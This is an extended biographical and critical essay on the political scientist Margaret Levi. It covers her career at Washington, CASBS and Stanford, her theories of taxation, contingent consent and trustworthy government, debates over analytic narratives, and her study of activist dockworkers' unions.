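# Margaret Levi: the career and ideas of a political scientist, from taxation and consent to AI governance

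## Education, the University of Washington and Stanford

Margaret Levi (born 1947) is an American political scientist who studies why people do what governments and organizations ask of them, and why they sometimes refuse. No government can watch everyone, so every government depends on a good deal of willing cooperation. Levi has studied the sources of that cooperation in taxation, military service and labor unions, over a career spent mostly at the University of Washington in Seattle and then at Stanford University. Her best-known books are *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) and *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997). In more recent work, some of it on artificial intelligence, she proposes a new framework for thinking about the economy and government.

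### From Baltimore to Harvard

Levi grew up in Baltimore and traces her research to protests. In the *Johan Skytte Prize Speech* (2019), given on receiving a major award in political science, she recalled her mother taking two small daughters on civil rights marches in the 1950s and early 1960s. Levi learned from this that governments and laws often fail to serve all of their people equally. Her father had a passion for history and always argued that there was an economic story underneath the political one. In the interview *How citizen disaffection can drive changes in government* (2020), she told the physicist Jed Macosko that she became a "very historically-oriented political economist" as a result.

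Levi arrived at Bryn Mawr College in Pennsylvania hoping to understand human behavior through psychology, but went back to political science (A.B. 1968) after meeting a psychologist who talked about rats. A formative teacher there was Peter Bachrach, whose theory of "non-decision making" concerned people who never enter politics. Some groups do not lobby or vote because they fear reprisals or expect to get nowhere. This is a problem for anyone who studies consent, because a quiet population may be satisfied or frightened, and the two can look the same from outside. Levi was still grappling with this problem in her Skytte speech half a century later.

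Levi then went to Harvard, at first for a doctorate in urban and regional planning, wanting to do something useful for policy. After one year, the year of the Harvard student strike, Levi realized that the work they wanted to do was to study political problems as a scholar. The government department, Harvard's name for political science, needed some persuading that Levi was not trying to get in by the back door, but Levi's record in its courses convinced it. Levi received the Ph.D. in 1974.

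Levi wrote her dissertation about the police. She links the choice to the antiwar movement, and in particular to a black eye a police officer gave her at a demonstration outside the Federal Building in Boston in 1971. The dissertation treated the police both as an arm of state coercion and as workers with serious complaints about pay, benefits and safety.

### Seattle and Douglass North

After attending two private institutions, Levi wanted to teach at a public one, preferably on the West Coast. She joined the University of Washington in 1974, when Seattle was in a slump caused by Boeing's troubles and billboards carried a request for the last person leaving the city to turn out the lights. She planned to stay a couple of years but remained on the faculty for forty.

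Levi's first book, *Bureaucratic Insurgency: The Case of Police Unions* (1977), continued the work on the police. It already raises Levi's later question in an odd form, because the people a city employs to make others comply were organizing to press demands on the city. When Macosko suggested reissuing the book in 2020, with police reform back in the news, Levi answered that nobody needed to read it, though a new piece based on it was under way.

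A lunch with Douglass North changed the direction of Levi's work. North, an economic historian at the university who would share the Nobel prize in economics in 1993, telephoned in Levi's first weeks there. Levi and the Stanford political scientist Barry Weingast tell the story in their obituary *Douglass C. North* (2017). North was trying to explain how economies change over centuries and had found standard economic theory too narrow. He had studied Marx at Berkeley, wanted a refresher, and had heard that the new assistant professor knew something about Marxism. Their conversations turned into an undergraduate seminar that they taught together every year for almost a decade. They also founded an undergraduate program in political economy, as Levi and Weingast (2015) recount in *Douglass North was a visionary*, which describes Levi as "transformed" by the exchange.

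The transformation was toward rational choice, which explains political outcomes by the choices of people who pursue goals under constraints. For example, a ruler wants revenue, while a taxpayer wants to keep the money but also wants safe roads. The analyst works out what each can do, what each would give up by doing it and what each expects the other to do, then checks whether such choices would have produced the actual outcome. Many of the constraints are institutions, in North's sense of the written or customary rules that shape how people deal with one another.

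A study that North later wrote with Weingast illustrates how much a rule can matter. Before England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, a loan to the crown was a personal arrangement with the king, who could change its terms at will, so lenders lent little. Afterward, loans became acts of Parliament, and a king who altered one alone risked losing the throne. Government debt rose from about £1 million to £16.7 million in nine years. The historian Steve Pincus and the political scientist James Robinson have pointed out that the rules were already official before the revolution. Levi and Weingast accept this but reply that the rules had not held in practice until then. The exchange matters for Levi's own subject because it shifts attention from what the rules are to why people keep them.

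Rational choice makes that question harder because of free riders, who enjoy a shared benefit without contributing their share. An army protects tax evaders along with everybody else. A person who counts only private gains and losses will let others contribute, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody contributes. Yet plenty of people do pay their taxes, enlist and join unions. In *Structure and Change in Economic History* (1981), North made a first attempt at an explanation, in which shared ideology limits free riding. Levi still assumed that individuals calculate, but broadened what they take into account. In this view, people have norms, emotions and communities, and sometimes act against their own interest. They also dislike being suckers, so even those who think it right to contribute will want to know that others are contributing too. Levi gave Macosko the small example of jaywalking.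 Levi's husband, Robert Kaplan, remembers when nobody in Seattle jaywalked, and regards today's jaywalkers as a sign that social order is breaking down.

In *The Power of Beliefs*, an autobiographical essay in the *Annual Review of Political Science* (2022), Levi concedes that it may seem odd for moral concerns to lead a scholar to rational choice, but stresses that hers was a modified version. The modification carries a risk, because once ethics and emotion count among people's goals, an analyst can make almost any behavior look rational after the fact. Levi recognizes this risk, and said in the Skytte speech that a model was needed to tell a plausible reading of history from a "just-so-story." It is fair to ask whether the models in each of her books do this well enough, beginning with *Of Rule and Revenue*, which came directly out of her teaching with North.

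Labor became central to Levi's work in the 1990s. From 1996 to 2000 Levi held the University of Washington's Harry Bridges Chair and directed its center for labor studies, both of which honor the longtime leader of the West Coast longshore union. Levi's work in the post went beyond scholarship. Stanford University's profile *Margaret Levi* records that in those years Levi advised the organizing arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, sat on a workers' rights board in Seattle and took part in a campus teach-in on the future of labor. Levi also joined the campaign against sweatshops that made clothing for American universities, and served for years on the university committees that oversaw licensing of its name. The International Studies Association later gave Levi its activist-scholar award, citing the sweatshop work in particular. The longshore union became the starting point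 for *In the Interest of Others* (2013), which Levi wrote with John Ahlquist.

Levi directed a second center at Washington, for the Comparative Historical Analysis of Organizations and States (CHAOS). The full name is a fair description of her method. She compares unions or governments from different countries and centuries and asks why members or citizens complied in one case and not in another.

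### The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences

The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS) is a residential research center on a hilltop at Stanford. The Ford Foundation funded it, and it opened in 1954 as the world's second institute for advanced study, after the one in Princeton, according to Social Science Space's *A Pioneering Behavioral Science Think Tank at the Crossroads* (2014). Scholars come for up to a year, free of teaching, to write and talk to people from other disciplines. Books associated with it include John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*.

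Levi first went there as a fellow in 1993–94, to write about conscription, and joined a group of economists and political scientists who shared North's interest in history and the state: Weingast, Robert Bates, Avner Greif and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal. Levi says their conversations delayed the conscription book but much improved it. The conversations also led to a joint book on method, *Analytic Narratives* (1998). It uses game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best move depends on what others do, to model particular historical episodes. With such a model, a historian can work out what would have happened if someone had chosen differently, and can make predictions that test the explanation.

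Levi joined the CASBS board in 2002 and chaired it from 2007 to 2009. During those years the center, previously independent, became part of Stanford. The center approached Levi about the directorship three times. Levi declined twice, then accepted because the third approach came with a promise of change. Levi became the tenth director on March 31, 2014, the date given in Social Science Space's announcement, *New Director Named at Stanford's CASBS* (2013).

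Levi, the new director, complained that CASBS had become "monastic, or hermetic." It protected individual scholars so well that they had little reason to work together. It also could not easily raise money for them, because donors who heard that professors wanted a year off to do great work tended to ask whether that was already their job. No one could prove that Rawls had needed the center to write the book, but Levi felt able to say that *Analytic Narratives* would not have existed without it. She concluded that the center should put more of its effort into groups. The first three planned groups dealt with intimacy in later life, the influence of émigrés, and the future of work, and she expected some to fail.

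The group on work mattered most for Levi's own thinking. It worked for a year and a half on a Rockefeller Foundation grant and published more than 80 short articles in the magazine *Pacific Standard*. When its members met in the spring of 2016 to decide whether to continue, they concluded that their real subject was wider than jobs. Levi wrote in the *Director's Message, Fall 2016* that they had been discussing "moral economies," the obligations that tie together a society's people, government, businesses and nonprofits. These discussions led to the program Creating a New Moral Political Economy, which Levi ran with Zachary Ugolnik. The Hewlett Foundation (2021), one of the program's two main funders, counted more than 100 academics and other thinkers in the program's network by the third year. An issue of the journal *Dædalus*, edited by Levi and the political scientist Henry Farrell, followed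 in 2023.

Other programs took up digital technology, the evaluation of public policy, and climate change. The center also started a podcast, *Human Centered*, and, during the pandemic, a webcast series, *Social Science for a World in Crisis*. Its neighbors in Silicon Valley began to ask for help. Levi mentions a meeting organized for OpenAI in the *Director's Message, Spring 2019*.

The center changed less than Levi had suggested in 2014, when she talked of shorter residencies, from a couple of weeks to nine months. The *Director's Message, Summer 2017* describes a traditional one-year fellowship with multi-year research programs alongside it. About a quarter of the 2016–17 fellows belonged to one of the projects, so most were still there to do their own work. By the fall of 2020 the center had the budgeted money for a new collaborative research building, which Levi thought essential, but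 was still waiting for the county's approval. Levi's letters also claim that the programs were creating new fields of research, but she was writing to the center's friends and supporters, so the claim should be treated with some caution. The narrower claim that the programs attracted outside money is better supported. Foundations that had little interest in individual sabbaticals were willing to pay for group projects, and those grants helped to cover the center's staff.

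Levi stepped down as director at the end of August 2022. Walter Powell, a Stanford sociologist who had helped lead the group on work, took over for a year and credited her with "reinvigorating and reimagining CASBS while retaining its best features." The center has had trouble keeping directors since. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had chaired its board under Levi, became director in July 2026 and left almost immediately for the AI company Anthropic (Social Science Space 2026). Lara Tiedens, twice the interim director, has held the permanent post since September.

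### Honors and current work

Levi was president of the American Political Science Association, the highest office in the American profession, in 2004–05, and used the presidential address to call for a new theory of government. Four learned societies have elected Levi since 2001, each by a vote of existing members who judge a scholar's whole body of work. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2001) and the American Philosophical Society (2018) draw on all fields of learning. The National Academy of Sciences (2015) elects members for original research. Bates, from the 1993–94 group, was elected to it the same year, which Levi told CASBS (2015) made the moment sweeter. The British Academy, which covers the humanities and social sciences, made Levi a corresponding fellow, its category for scholars based abroad, in 2022.

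In 2014, Levi received the University of Rochester's William H. Riker Prize, given for a sustained program of research that has advanced the scientific study of politics. Uppsala University (2019) announced her as the 25th recipient of the Johan Skytte Prize, which goes each year to the person who has made the "most valuable contribution to political science." The university cited her for having "laid the foundations of our understanding of why citizens accept state coercion," and mentioned historical knowledge alongside theory. She received an honorary doctorate from the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid the same year. Levi is also the Robert Dahl Fellow of the American Academy of Political and Social Science. Stanford's profile gives both 2015 and 2017 for that fellowship, and the biography *Margaret Levi* from INET, an economic research institute, supports the later date.

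In September 2022 Levi moved across campus to Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law as a senior fellow. Her main project there is a book on political equality with the economist Tim Besley and the political scientist Pablo Beramendi. They ask what it would mean to live in a community of political equals, and what a democracy gives up in one respect, such as representation, when it pursues equality in another, such as participation. Levi published an article on the principles of political equality in the *Annual Review of Political Science* in 2026.

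Levi is now professor emerita at both Stanford and Washington, a faculty fellow at CASBS and a visiting professor at the London School of Economics. She also co-directs the Ethics and Society Review, a process begun at CASBS that requires Stanford researchers to address their projects' risks to society before they receive grant money.

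## Why people pay taxes and accept conscription

### The predatory theory of rule

In *Of Rule and Revenue*, Levi assumes that rulers collect as much revenue as they can, because they need money for whatever they want to do, whether that is conquest, security or better roads. This is the predatory theory of rule, in which a "ruler" can be a king, a senate or a cabinet. But if all rulers share this aim, it cannot explain why one government sells the right to collect taxes while another taxes incomes. Levi attributes such differences to three constraints that vary from ruler to ruler.

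One constraint on rulers is their relative bargaining power. A king who cannot fight without his nobles has to offer them something in return for their money, perhaps an exemption or a say in how he spends it. Another is transaction costs, the costs of making, monitoring and enforcing an agreement or policy, in this case mainly a tax. To tax sheep, for example, a ruler needs someone to count them. The last is the discount rate, meaning how much less a ruler values revenue next year than revenue today. It rises when rulers doubt that they will still be in power to collect.

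The discount rate matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose a ruler can take 100 a year from a province indefinitely, or take 300 this year and only 50 a year afterward, because the farmers will have sold their oxen to pay. If the ruler has a 90% chance of surviving each year in power, the gentle policy is worth 1,000 in expected revenue and the harsh one 750. If the chance is only 50%, the gentle policy is worth 200 and the harsh one 350, so an insecure ruler does more damage than a secure one who is equally greedy.

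Levi applied the theory to republican Rome, medieval and Renaissance France and England, Britain's first income tax, and the income tax in modern Australia. Rome is the case that later scholars can test most directly. The Republic auctioned the right to collect taxes in its provinces to private contractors, or tax farmers, who paid the state in advance and bore the loss if they collected too little. In *Rule and Revenue in Egypt and Rome* (2007), the ancient historian Andrew Monson examined each constraint in Levi's account in turn.

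Bargaining power explains well who paid. Rome needed Italians as recruits and feared riots in the capital, and it suspended direct taxes on Italian land in 167 BC. The burden fell on provincials, who were too scattered and different from one another to resist together.

Transaction costs are a weaker explanation. Levi argued that Rome turned to tax farmers because it was expanding into unfamiliar territory that it could not easily measure or monitor. But she admitted that tax farmers may have raised these costs as much as they lowered them. The early emperors also had a vast territory and few officials, yet they relied on tax farmers much less, so these difficulties cannot explain why the system changed.

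Monson finds the discount rate more persuasive. Politicians in the late Republic held office briefly and had reason to fear their rivals, so money paid in advance suited them. During the civil wars Brutus and Cassius supposedly took ten years' taxes from the province of Asia in a single year, and Mark Antony then took another nine years' worth. Once Augustus had won and could expect to stay in power, tax farmers lost the right to collect most direct taxes. Historians disagree, however, about how far his reforms went, and a ruler with a monopoly of force could also have used it to raise taxes.

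Monson therefore looked at Egypt, where tax records survive on papyrus and potsherds. In the last two centuries before Rome annexed it in 30 BC, the kingdom had a major revolt or civil war at least once a generation and suffered many of the same abuses as the late Republic. The evidence suggests that taxes became lighter after the annexation, when politics became more stable. This correlation agrees with Levi's hypothesis, but Monson calls Egypt only a "partially independent" case because it came under the same new regime.

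Britain's income tax shows these constraints in a more secure state. The IEA's *An Introduction to Taxation* records that the prime minister, William Pitt, introduced it in 1799 to pay for war with France. Pitt had to bargain with a Parliament full of the people whose incomes he proposed to tax, and the war strengthened his position. Transaction costs were a serious problem because taxpayers declared their own incomes. The tax raised about £6 million in its first year, against the £10 million Pitt had hoped for. In 1803 his successor, Henry Addington, began collecting much of it at the source, for example by having tenants deduct the tax before paying their rent. Addington halved the top rate and raised nearly as much. By 1816 the government could collect the tax and wanted to keep it, but the war was over and Parliament voted to end it.

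### Quasi-voluntary compliance

Levi began the book expecting the practical side of collection to matter most. For example, a government cannot tax incomes if nobody earns a wage, or collect port taxes if it has no port. She found instead, as she explained in *How citizen disaffection can drive changes in government*, that "the big cost of extraction was a political transaction cost," meaning the cost of getting people to comply or of dealing with them if they revolted, as when some of Rome's subjects and some of the French killed their tax collectors.

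This helps explain why England came to tax more heavily than France, although English kings had conceded more. People accepted a tax more readily when Parliament had agreed to it and could ask where the money went. A ruler can therefore collect more by giving up some power, which is an awkward conclusion for a theory that treats rulers as predators but is still consistent with it.

Levi called the resulting behavior quasi-voluntary compliance. People choose to comply, but the government punishes those who do not. The punishment matters but is usually too weak to explain most of the payments.

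Suppose someone owes a tax of 100 and has a 5% chance of being caught if they evade it. Anyone caught must pay the tax plus a fine of 200, or 300 in all, so evasion costs 15 on average, while honesty costs 100. Fear alone would make paying worthwhile only if the chance of detection rose to one in three or the fine rose to 1,900. A very cautious person might pay anyway, and a wage earner whose employer reports the wage to the tax office is far more likely to be caught. But the calculation clearly favors cheating for a shopkeeper paid in cash, and many shopkeepers still pay.

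Now suppose the shopkeeper thinks it right to contribute if the tax is fair and at least four in five others are paying. When both conditions hold, the shopkeeper counts cheating as a moral loss worth 90. This raises the total loss from cheating to 105, so the shopkeeper pays. If the others stop paying, the sense of obligation goes and the loss falls back to 15. If the government stops enforcing the tax, the loss falls to 90. The shopkeeper keeps the money in both cases, because neither conscience nor fear of the penalty is enough alone.

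Catching tax evaders also reassures everyone else that they are not suckers for paying. If shopkeepers pay only when enough others do, a town where 90% pay will stay honest, while evasion will spread in one where 60% pay, even if the tax, fine and auditors are the same. In Levi's chapter on Australia, tax avoidance by the well-off created this kind of danger by giving other Australians a reason to ask why they should pay in full.

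The example's weak point is the figure of 90 for conscience, which was invented and is just large enough to make the person pay. Supporting the theory requires cases in which some people had reason to think the government unfair, others did not, and the two groups then behaved differently. Levi found such cases in military service.

### Contingent consent

In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism*, Levi compared Britain, France, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi 2019), she wanted to explain why young men did or did not volunteer for the wars of the twentieth century. Governments were asking them to risk their lives, so a token sense of duty would not be enough to make them volunteer.

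Levi explained compliance as contingent consent, a willingness to comply if people see the government as trustworthy and if others do their part. If this is right, the same people may accept one demand and refuse another, and groups that the government has treated badly should refuse more often. She compared this explanation with three others. People might obey out of habit, in which case few would refuse and a change in policy would make little difference. They might serve from ideology, because they believed in the nation or the cause whatever the government did. Or they might follow self-interest, weighing the pay and the danger against the penalty for refusing.

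Canada is a good test because English and French speakers faced the same government and the same wars. In both world wars English Canadians volunteered in large numbers and French Canadians resisted. Levi traces the difference to how the federal government had treated French Canadians. They believed that it had broken its promises of bilingual education and respect for their language. They also feared, with reason, that officers would give orders only in English, which some could not follow. They held that the constitution allowed conscription only if Canada was invaded.

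In 1942, the Canadian government asked voters to release it from its promise not to conscript men for service overseas. Most agreed, but more than 70% of voters in Quebec refused.

Habit cannot explain so wide a gap between citizens of one country. Ideology explains more, but a general objection to war or to Canada would not explain why many French Canadians objected specifically to service abroad. Self-interest also explains part of the gap. Serving in an army that gives orders in one language is more dangerous for people who speak another, so the language problem was a practical risk as well as an insult. But English Canadians had just as much to lose by dying in battle, and self-interest does not easily explain why so many of them volunteered before conscription.

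Most of the first Canadian contingent in 1914 had been born in the British Isles, and these volunteers may have enlisted out of attachment to Britain, with little thought for whether Ottawa kept its promises. The Canadian case is therefore stronger evidence that contingent consent explains refusal than that it explains volunteering.

Refusal is also hard to interpret as evidence, because some people dodge service out of fear or laziness. Levi accepts this, and used newspaper editorials, sermons and other public statements to find out what each community thought it was being asked to do. Class could divide a country much as language could. Working-class Australians opposed conscription in the First World War, and Australia rejected it in two national votes.

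### *Analytic Narratives* and its critics

Levi also wrote about conscription in her chapter of the joint book *Analytic Narratives* (1998). Bates, Greif and colleagues describe the chapter as a study of how conscription laws changed in France, the United States and Prussia during the nineteenth century. Earlier laws let a man with money avoid the draft by sending a substitute or paying a fee, which was $300 in the American Civil War. Governments later abolished both options and moved toward universal service.

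Levi disagreed with historians, who had usually attributed the change to democracy or military efficiency. The economist Philippe Mongin (2018) sets out her objections in a survey also titled *Analytic Narratives*. A professional army would have been more efficient than either system, and the timing doesn't fit democracy, because some countries made the change before universal suffrage and others after it.

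Levi's explanation has three main actors. The army wants effective troops. The government does too, but it also has to consider the economy, which loses workers to the draft. The legislature follows whichever coalition of social groups is dominant. Armies and governments then wanted more men, and the middle class switched its alliance from the traditional elites to the workers, as all the groups came to value equality more. The older explanations are parts of this one.

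The book was meant to offer a general method. A historian first uses the narrative to identify the main actors, their goals, their options and the order in which they acted. The historian then builds a model, usually a game in which players move in turn, and finds its equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Finally, the historian changes one condition at a time and works out how the equilibrium would shift. This last step, which economists call comparative statics, produces the method's testable predictions.

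In Jean-Laurent Rosenthal's model, for example, only the king can start a war, and an elite with its own tax revenue then decides whether to help pay for it. Each would like the other to bear the cost. According to Mongin's summary of the result, wars should be more frequent the larger the king's share of the revenue, which is a testable claim about France and England.

Levi's conscription chapter fits the method least well of the five, since it is the only one without a formal model. Mongin thinks this matters because, without a model, it is hard to say exactly what an equilibrium is or how far it would move. *Analytic Narratives Revisited* (2000), which Levi co-wrote, endorsed "the requirement of a formal model." But in *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies* (2022), Levi and Weingast say that formalization is not required and offer the conscription chapter as proof that the logic of a game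 can be enough. They do not count *Of Rule and Revenue* as an analytic narrative because its model did not produce the kind of testable predictions the method requires.

The best-known attack on the book came from Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist who had himself written a good deal about rational choice. In "Rational Choice History: A Case of Excessive Ambition," published in the *American Political Science Review*, Elster (2000) argued that a rational-choice explanation needs evidence that people had the goals and beliefs it attributes to them, and that they acted for those reasons. Showing that an action would have been sensible for someone with those goals and beliefs is not enough. The action itself cannot serve as the evidence, since it is what needs explaining. Without other evidence, a model that yields the right outcome only describes how things might have happened.

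The objection is stronger when the actors are groups. The members of an "elite" or a "legislature" may want different things, so treating the group as a single calculating player leaves out much of its politics. Individuals also act from anger, honor or wishful thinking, and even the calmest often cannot calculate in a war or a revolution, because nobody knows the odds. Elster concluded that social scientists can identify smaller mechanisms that recur in history, but cannot derive large and complex events from a theory of rational action.

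The five authors replied in the same issue. They presented the book as an answer to the practical problem of how scholars who know one place and period well can use that knowledge to build and test theories that may apply elsewhere. They defended formal models as a way to make an argument explicit, so that others can see what it assumes and whether its conclusions follow.

Levi and Weingast later illustrated the same defense with a game from the original book. A country keeps a large army and its neighbor does not attack. The army may have deterred the neighbor, or the neighbor may never have meant to attack, in which case the army was a waste of money. Both explanations are consistent with the peace, but the model shows that they rest on different beliefs about what would follow an attack, so historians can look for evidence of those beliefs in the archives. The model also rules out some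 explanations, because in equilibrium a player's beliefs about the others have to be consistent with their strategies.

This answers the charge that a rational-choice historian can make up anything. A model with stated assumptions is easier to refute than a loose narrative, and ordinary historians also attribute motives to people, often with less care. But the authors and Elster agree in principle that evidence about beliefs is needed. They still disagree about whether the chapters supply enough of it, and a defense of the method cannot settle that.

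The points about emotion and collective actors also still hold. Levi and Weingast accept that emotions such as resentment can be part of an explanation, and cite Elster's own work on them. They suggest that behavioral economics, which studies how people depart from strict rationality, might even replace rational choice as the basis of the method, but they have not tried it.

Levi's conscription chapter is open to both criticisms. Its main actors are an army, a government and a legislature, and part of its explanation is that social groups came to care more about equality. If the main evidence for this new preference is that the laws became more equal, the argument is circular. The Canadian study comes closer to what Elster asked for, because the editorials and sermons record grievances separately from the decision to enlist. But these are the words of editors and priests, and the men who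 stayed home may have had other reasons.

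## Trust, unions and a moral political economy

### Trust and trustworthiness

Contingent consent depends on people seeing their government as trustworthy, which is different from trusting it. Trust is an attitude toward a person or institution, while trustworthiness is that person or institution's ability and willingness to keep a promise. One often exists without the other. A swindler's victims trust someone untrustworthy, and a frightened patient may distrust an excellent doctor.

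Levi wrote *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) with the sociologist Karen Cook and the political theorist Russell Hardin. They define trust narrowly. As Levi summarizes the definition in *Why We Need a New Theory of Government* (2006), her presidential address to the American Political Science Association, trust is a rational belief that someone has the motives and competence to do a particular task, based on considerable personal knowledge and continuing dealings. By this definition, people can trust a neighbor to feed the cat without trusting them with a loan. They can hardly trust a tax office, because they know almost nothing about the people who work there.

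Yet strangers cooperate all the time, and the book argues that institutions often make this possible where trust is absent. Someone who buys a house from a stranger relies on a contract, a public register of owners and a court that will hear complaints. The address applies the same argument to government: "Organizational design, not personal trust, is the key." Citizens need assurance that officials will do their duty, and that someone will catch and punish those who do not. Some distrust is useful because it leads people to demand checks on power. Trust can even hinder wider cooperation when insecure people fall back on networks of people they know and those networks follow ethnic or religious lines.

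This argument depends heavily on its narrow definition of trust. If trust requires close personal knowledge, cooperation among strangers happens without trust almost by definition. Someone who uses the word more loosely, to mean a general expectation that most people are honest, could accept the example of the house and reply that registers and courts work only because most clerks and judges behave well when nobody is watching.

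Some of Levi's later evidence also suggests that personal trust matters more than the book's title implies. *Trustworthy Government* (Levi 2022) reviews research on COVID-19 in which people complied more readily with advice from religious leaders, pharmacists or their own doctors. The political scientist Prerna Singh found a similar pattern in the history of smallpox. China sent messengers whose message fitted the local culture, while India eradicated the disease only in the 1970s, when local religious leaders joined the effort. Levi still holds that citizens should not have to rely on trust when they deal with government. The two positions are compatible because a trusted priest who persuades people to accept a vaccine still cannot make it safe.

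### The virtuous circle

In her 2006 address, Levi asks how a country with a bad government can get a good one. Political scientists could explain why some governments last and others collapse, but had no theory of how to build one. Levi lists four ingredients: institutions that give officials the right incentives, capable leaders, realistic beliefs about what government can do, and a preference for outcomes that people may have thought out of reach, such as clean government.

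Institutions alone do not determine how a country develops. India and Pakistan inherited the same formal institutions from colonial rule, and Levi attributes part of the later difference between them to the approaches of their first leaders, Nehru and Jinnah. Beliefs can also keep a bad system going. If everyone expects officials to take bribes, a driver who refuses to pay one just waits longer for a license, so even people who hate corruption take part in it.

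The address also questions the language of bargaining, which was central to *Of Rule and Revenue*. The term suits a crown's dealings with a parliament, but it poorly describes how higher castes dealt with untouchables before Indian independence, or how settlers dealt with the indigenous peoples of Australia and North America. An arrangement may be stable only because the losers cannot challenge it.

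Leadership is the least developed ingredient. Levi admits that nobody has a general model of where good leaders come from. Without one, it is too easy to call leaders good because their governments succeeded.

Levi later worked with her former student Audrey Sacks and the psychologist Tom Tyler to explain how good government might sustain itself through a "virtuous circle." When a government delivers services competently and treats people fairly, they form legitimating beliefs that it has the right to rule, and feel obliged to obey. They comply more, so the government has more revenue and can provide more services. The circle can also run backward. A government that cannot collect taxes cannot pay its officials, who may then take their "salaries" from citizens by force, leading the citizens to arm themselves.

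The three researchers tested the idea with the Afrobarometer, a series of opinion surveys in African countries, and found evidence that such a circle can exist. But they measured legitimacy by asking people whether they were willing to comply with tax requirements, and had no data on whether the same people paid. The surveys therefore provide much stronger evidence about the link between a government's performance and people's beliefs than about the link between those beliefs and whether people complied.

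The link between government performance and belief is not straightforward. Levi notes in the 2019 chapter on legitimating beliefs that badly served rural people often trust their government more than people with fairly decent services do. The best explanation so far is that rural people expect less. If so, a government that improves its services could lose support by raising expectations faster than it can meet them. The evidence on foreign aid is also mixed. Sacks found from surveys in Zambia that donor aid improved relations between citizens and the state, while researchers who ran field experiments in Uganda found the opposite.

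In the 2006 address Levi had deliberately avoided the word "legitimacy" because she thought no one had worked out which of its elements were necessary or how to measure them. The 2019 chapter uses the word, with the concession that trustworthiness is "at best, a necessary but not sufficient condition" for legitimating beliefs. People also need to accept the justification for who holds power and what they do with it. After the American Civil War, for example, many white Southerners saw the national government as an alien ruler that violated local values, an objection that better services would not have answered.

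This gives Levi three predictions about compliance. People who think a government neither trustworthy nor legitimate will comply only if forced. Those who think it trustworthy will comply as long as it makes free riders comply too, which is roughly what Levi had earlier called quasi-voluntary compliance. Those who think it both trustworthy and legitimate will comply without coercion or assurance that others will do the same. To test these predictions directly, a researcher would have to change one belief while holding the other constant, and Levi calls the difficulty of doing so "overwhelming." Levi also accepts that a monarchy or theocracy may have a claim to legitimacy while delivering very little, so the claim that trustworthiness is necessary for legitimacy applies mainly to democracies.

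Distrust is also only one reason people don't comply. In a 2021 survey of Americans that Levi cites, 67% of respondents had received a COVID-19 vaccine, 15% had not but were willing, and 18% were resistant. The unvaccinated mostly cited risks, often because nobody had explained the vaccine well to them, and distrust of the institutions behind it mattered far less. Others hesitated because they could not afford to lose a day's pay.

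### Why some dockworkers made sacrifices for strangers

People contribute to governments partly because they can be punished for refusing. It is harder to explain why anyone would make sacrifices for strangers who have no claim on them and cannot return the favor. In the 1930s, Chinese residents of San Francisco, Sydney and Melbourne asked local dockworkers for help against the Japanese invasion of Manchuria, and the dockworkers refused to load ships bound for Japan. In the 1980s, dockworkers took similar action against South African apartheid. They risked their pay, their jobs and sometimes jail.

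Levi and the political scientist John Ahlquist tried to explain this in *In the Interest of Others* (2013). They compared two unions that repeatedly took such action with two that did not. The activist unions were the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), on the American Pacific coast, and Australia's Waterside Workers Federation. The others were the Teamsters, who began as a truck drivers' union, and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts. According to the University of Washington's *About the Book*, these two "actively discouraged" political causes. The review *An injury to all* reports that the book uses "business unions" for those committed only to their members' welfare and "social movement unions" for those also committed to the welfare of the larger society.

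The book combines a formal model with a history of about eighty years of activism, though most of its evidence concerns the ILWU. Levi had close ties to the union's community, having held a chair named for the union's founding leader, Harry Bridges.

In Ahlquist and Levi's explanation, union leaders who fail to deliver better wages, safety and job security lose their members' support whatever their politics. At a formative moment in each activist union, leaders who had delivered these things and also had wider political commitments set rules that gave members a great deal of control. Members elected their officers directly, voted on contracts and debated political action before taking it. New members learned these habits, and much about world affairs, from older ones.

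Levi described one such debate to the physicist Sean Carroll in Mindscape's *Margaret Levi on Moral Political Economy* (2022). Ships in Sydney were loading ammunition for the Dutch to use against the rebellion in Indonesia. Some workers said at once that people had a right to rebel and that the union should stop the ships. Others wanted proof that the cargo was ammunition bound for Indonesia. The members had to examine the evidence and argue until they could vote. Those who lost a vote could raise the issue again later, but nearly all went along with the decision in the meantime.

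Such rules make a request for sacrifice more believable, because members who can vote their leaders out and check what they say have less reason to suspect that someone is using them. The debates could also change what members wanted, because they learned about people whose troubles they had not considered. By contrast, the book's chapter on the Teamsters and the ILA is titled "Pork, Perks, and Predation."

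Ahlquist and Levi chose unions in the same industry partly to address an alternative explanation, that activist unions simply attract activists. Levi said on Mindscape that the unions drew the same kind of workers and that all of them contained a mixture of political views. The ILWU and the ILA are the most useful pair to compare because their members do the same job in the same country. Both unions can stop a ship, so that power cannot explain why only the ILWU regularly did so for distant causes. The ILWU's activism also outlasted Bridges, an achievement highlighted in a review quoted on De Gruyter Brill's page for the book.

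These comparisons make self-selection an unlikely explanation for the whole difference, but they do not rule it out. Once a union has a reputation for activism, it may attract sympathetic recruits, so its later record is weaker evidence than its early record. Two groups with the same mixture of party loyalties may also differ in how willing they are to take risks. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow the same workers from before they joined. The rules may also explain less of the difference if West Coast dockworkers chose radical founding leaders because the workers themselves were already more radical than dockworkers elsewhere.

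It is also hard to apply the lesson elsewhere. Levi points out that most people have no equivalent of a ship they can refuse to load. Unions have become less common, with 6.4% of American private-sector workers belonging to one in the 2016 figures Levi gives, down from more than 35% in 1954. Many gig workers Levi has studied want a say at work but not a union, which they see as taking a cut of their pay and limiting their choices.

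### Community of fate and a new moral political economy

Ahlquist and Levi use the term "community of fate" for the people whose fortunes someone believes are tied to their own, and for whom they will make sacrifices. The idea comes from an old union slogan, "An injury to one is an injury to all." Almost everyone has a small community of fate, usually family and close friends. The activist dockworkers extended theirs to people they would never meet. They expected to live in a world where others would stand up for them if they were in trouble, though they did not expect Chinese peasants to repay them.

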